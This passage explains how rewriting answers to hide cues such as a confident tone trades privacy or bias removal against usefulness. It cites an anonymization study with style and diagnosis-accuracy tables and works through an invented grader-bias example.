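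Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, found such curves by automatically improving a rewriter's prompt. A language model reads the current prompt's scores for privacy and usefulness and proposes a change to the prompt. The program keeps a varied set of prompts that no other prompt beats on both scores. Each task needed only 222 labelled examples for training and validation.

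One of their tasks was to disguise the writing style of medical case descriptions while keeping the information needed to diagnose the patient. The style score measures how far the text moved from the original style, and the last column shows how often a model chose the right diagnosis from the rewritten text.

| Rewriter | Style score | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPII, which masks personal details only | 3.8 | 59.5% |
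| Gemma 3 with an optimized prompt | 14.3 | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 with an optimized prompt | 24.6 | 45.9% |
| DP-Prompt, a paraphraser with added randomness | 51.6 | 9.8% |

The first large change in style lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, the next lowered it by 11, and the last destroyed nearly all of the useful information. Some methods made a much worse trade-off between style and accuracy. Mistral in a guess-and-edit loop had a style score of 9.4 and led to only 41.2% correct diagnoses, so Gemma's optimized prompt was better on both measures. The style score doesn't show how much a probe could still infer, so a developer would have to measure that instead.

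The curve can be much flatter when the task doesn't depend on what the rewriter removes. On biographies, an optimized prompt for Gemma increased the share of people an attacker failed to identify from 68% to 78%, and a model could still name every person's occupation. A precise edit can also avoid most of the loss. In a post that mentioned "uni days", Qwen hid the author's education by changing the phrase to "weekdays" and left nearly everything else alone. Mistral reworded much more of the post but wrote "academic days", which still revealed the author's education.

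The best point on the curve depends on how much harm the supervisor's bias would do. In another invented example, half of the answers are right, and half have a confident tone while the rest are plain. The grader passes every right answer and 10% of the wrong plain ones. Each rewriter removes the tone from some answers and leaves it fully visible in the rest. It also makes the content of some answers unreadable, and the student is wrong about half of those. The last three columns show the student's error after training on the grader's marks, for three levels of bias.

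| Rewriter | Bits left about tone | Accuracy with correct labels | Grader passes 60% of wrong confident answers | The same, but only in a subject with a fifth of the answers | Grader passes 45% of wrong confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Light | 0.40 | 99% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Medium | 0.10 | 95% | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Heavy | 0 | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

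The medium rewriter is best when the grader is lenient in every subject, and the light rewriter is best when the grader is lenient in only one subject. At 45%, the student wouldn't copy the bias even with the tone visible, so rewriting only does damage. The heavy rewriter is never the best choice, even though it alone removes the cue completely.

A stronger rewrite is worthwhile when it prevents more mistakes from being copied than it causes by removing useful information. Moving from the light rewriter to the medium one lowers accuracy by 4 points and prevents about 30% of the mistakes the student would copy from the original text. The medium rewriter is therefore better only if the student would copy mistakes from the original text on more than about 13% of all answers.

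To estimate the bias, a developer can have the grader mark confident and hedged versions of the same answers, as described earlier. A developer with a few hundred expert labels can compare the candidate rewriters more directly by using each one to train a student on the grader's marks, then testing the students against the expert labels. This test also accounts for hard questions and unevenly hidden cues, which the invented example leaves out. If the bias is so large that most wrong answers pass whatever their tone, no point on the curve will be good enough by itself, and the developer must also correct the cutoff or the labels.
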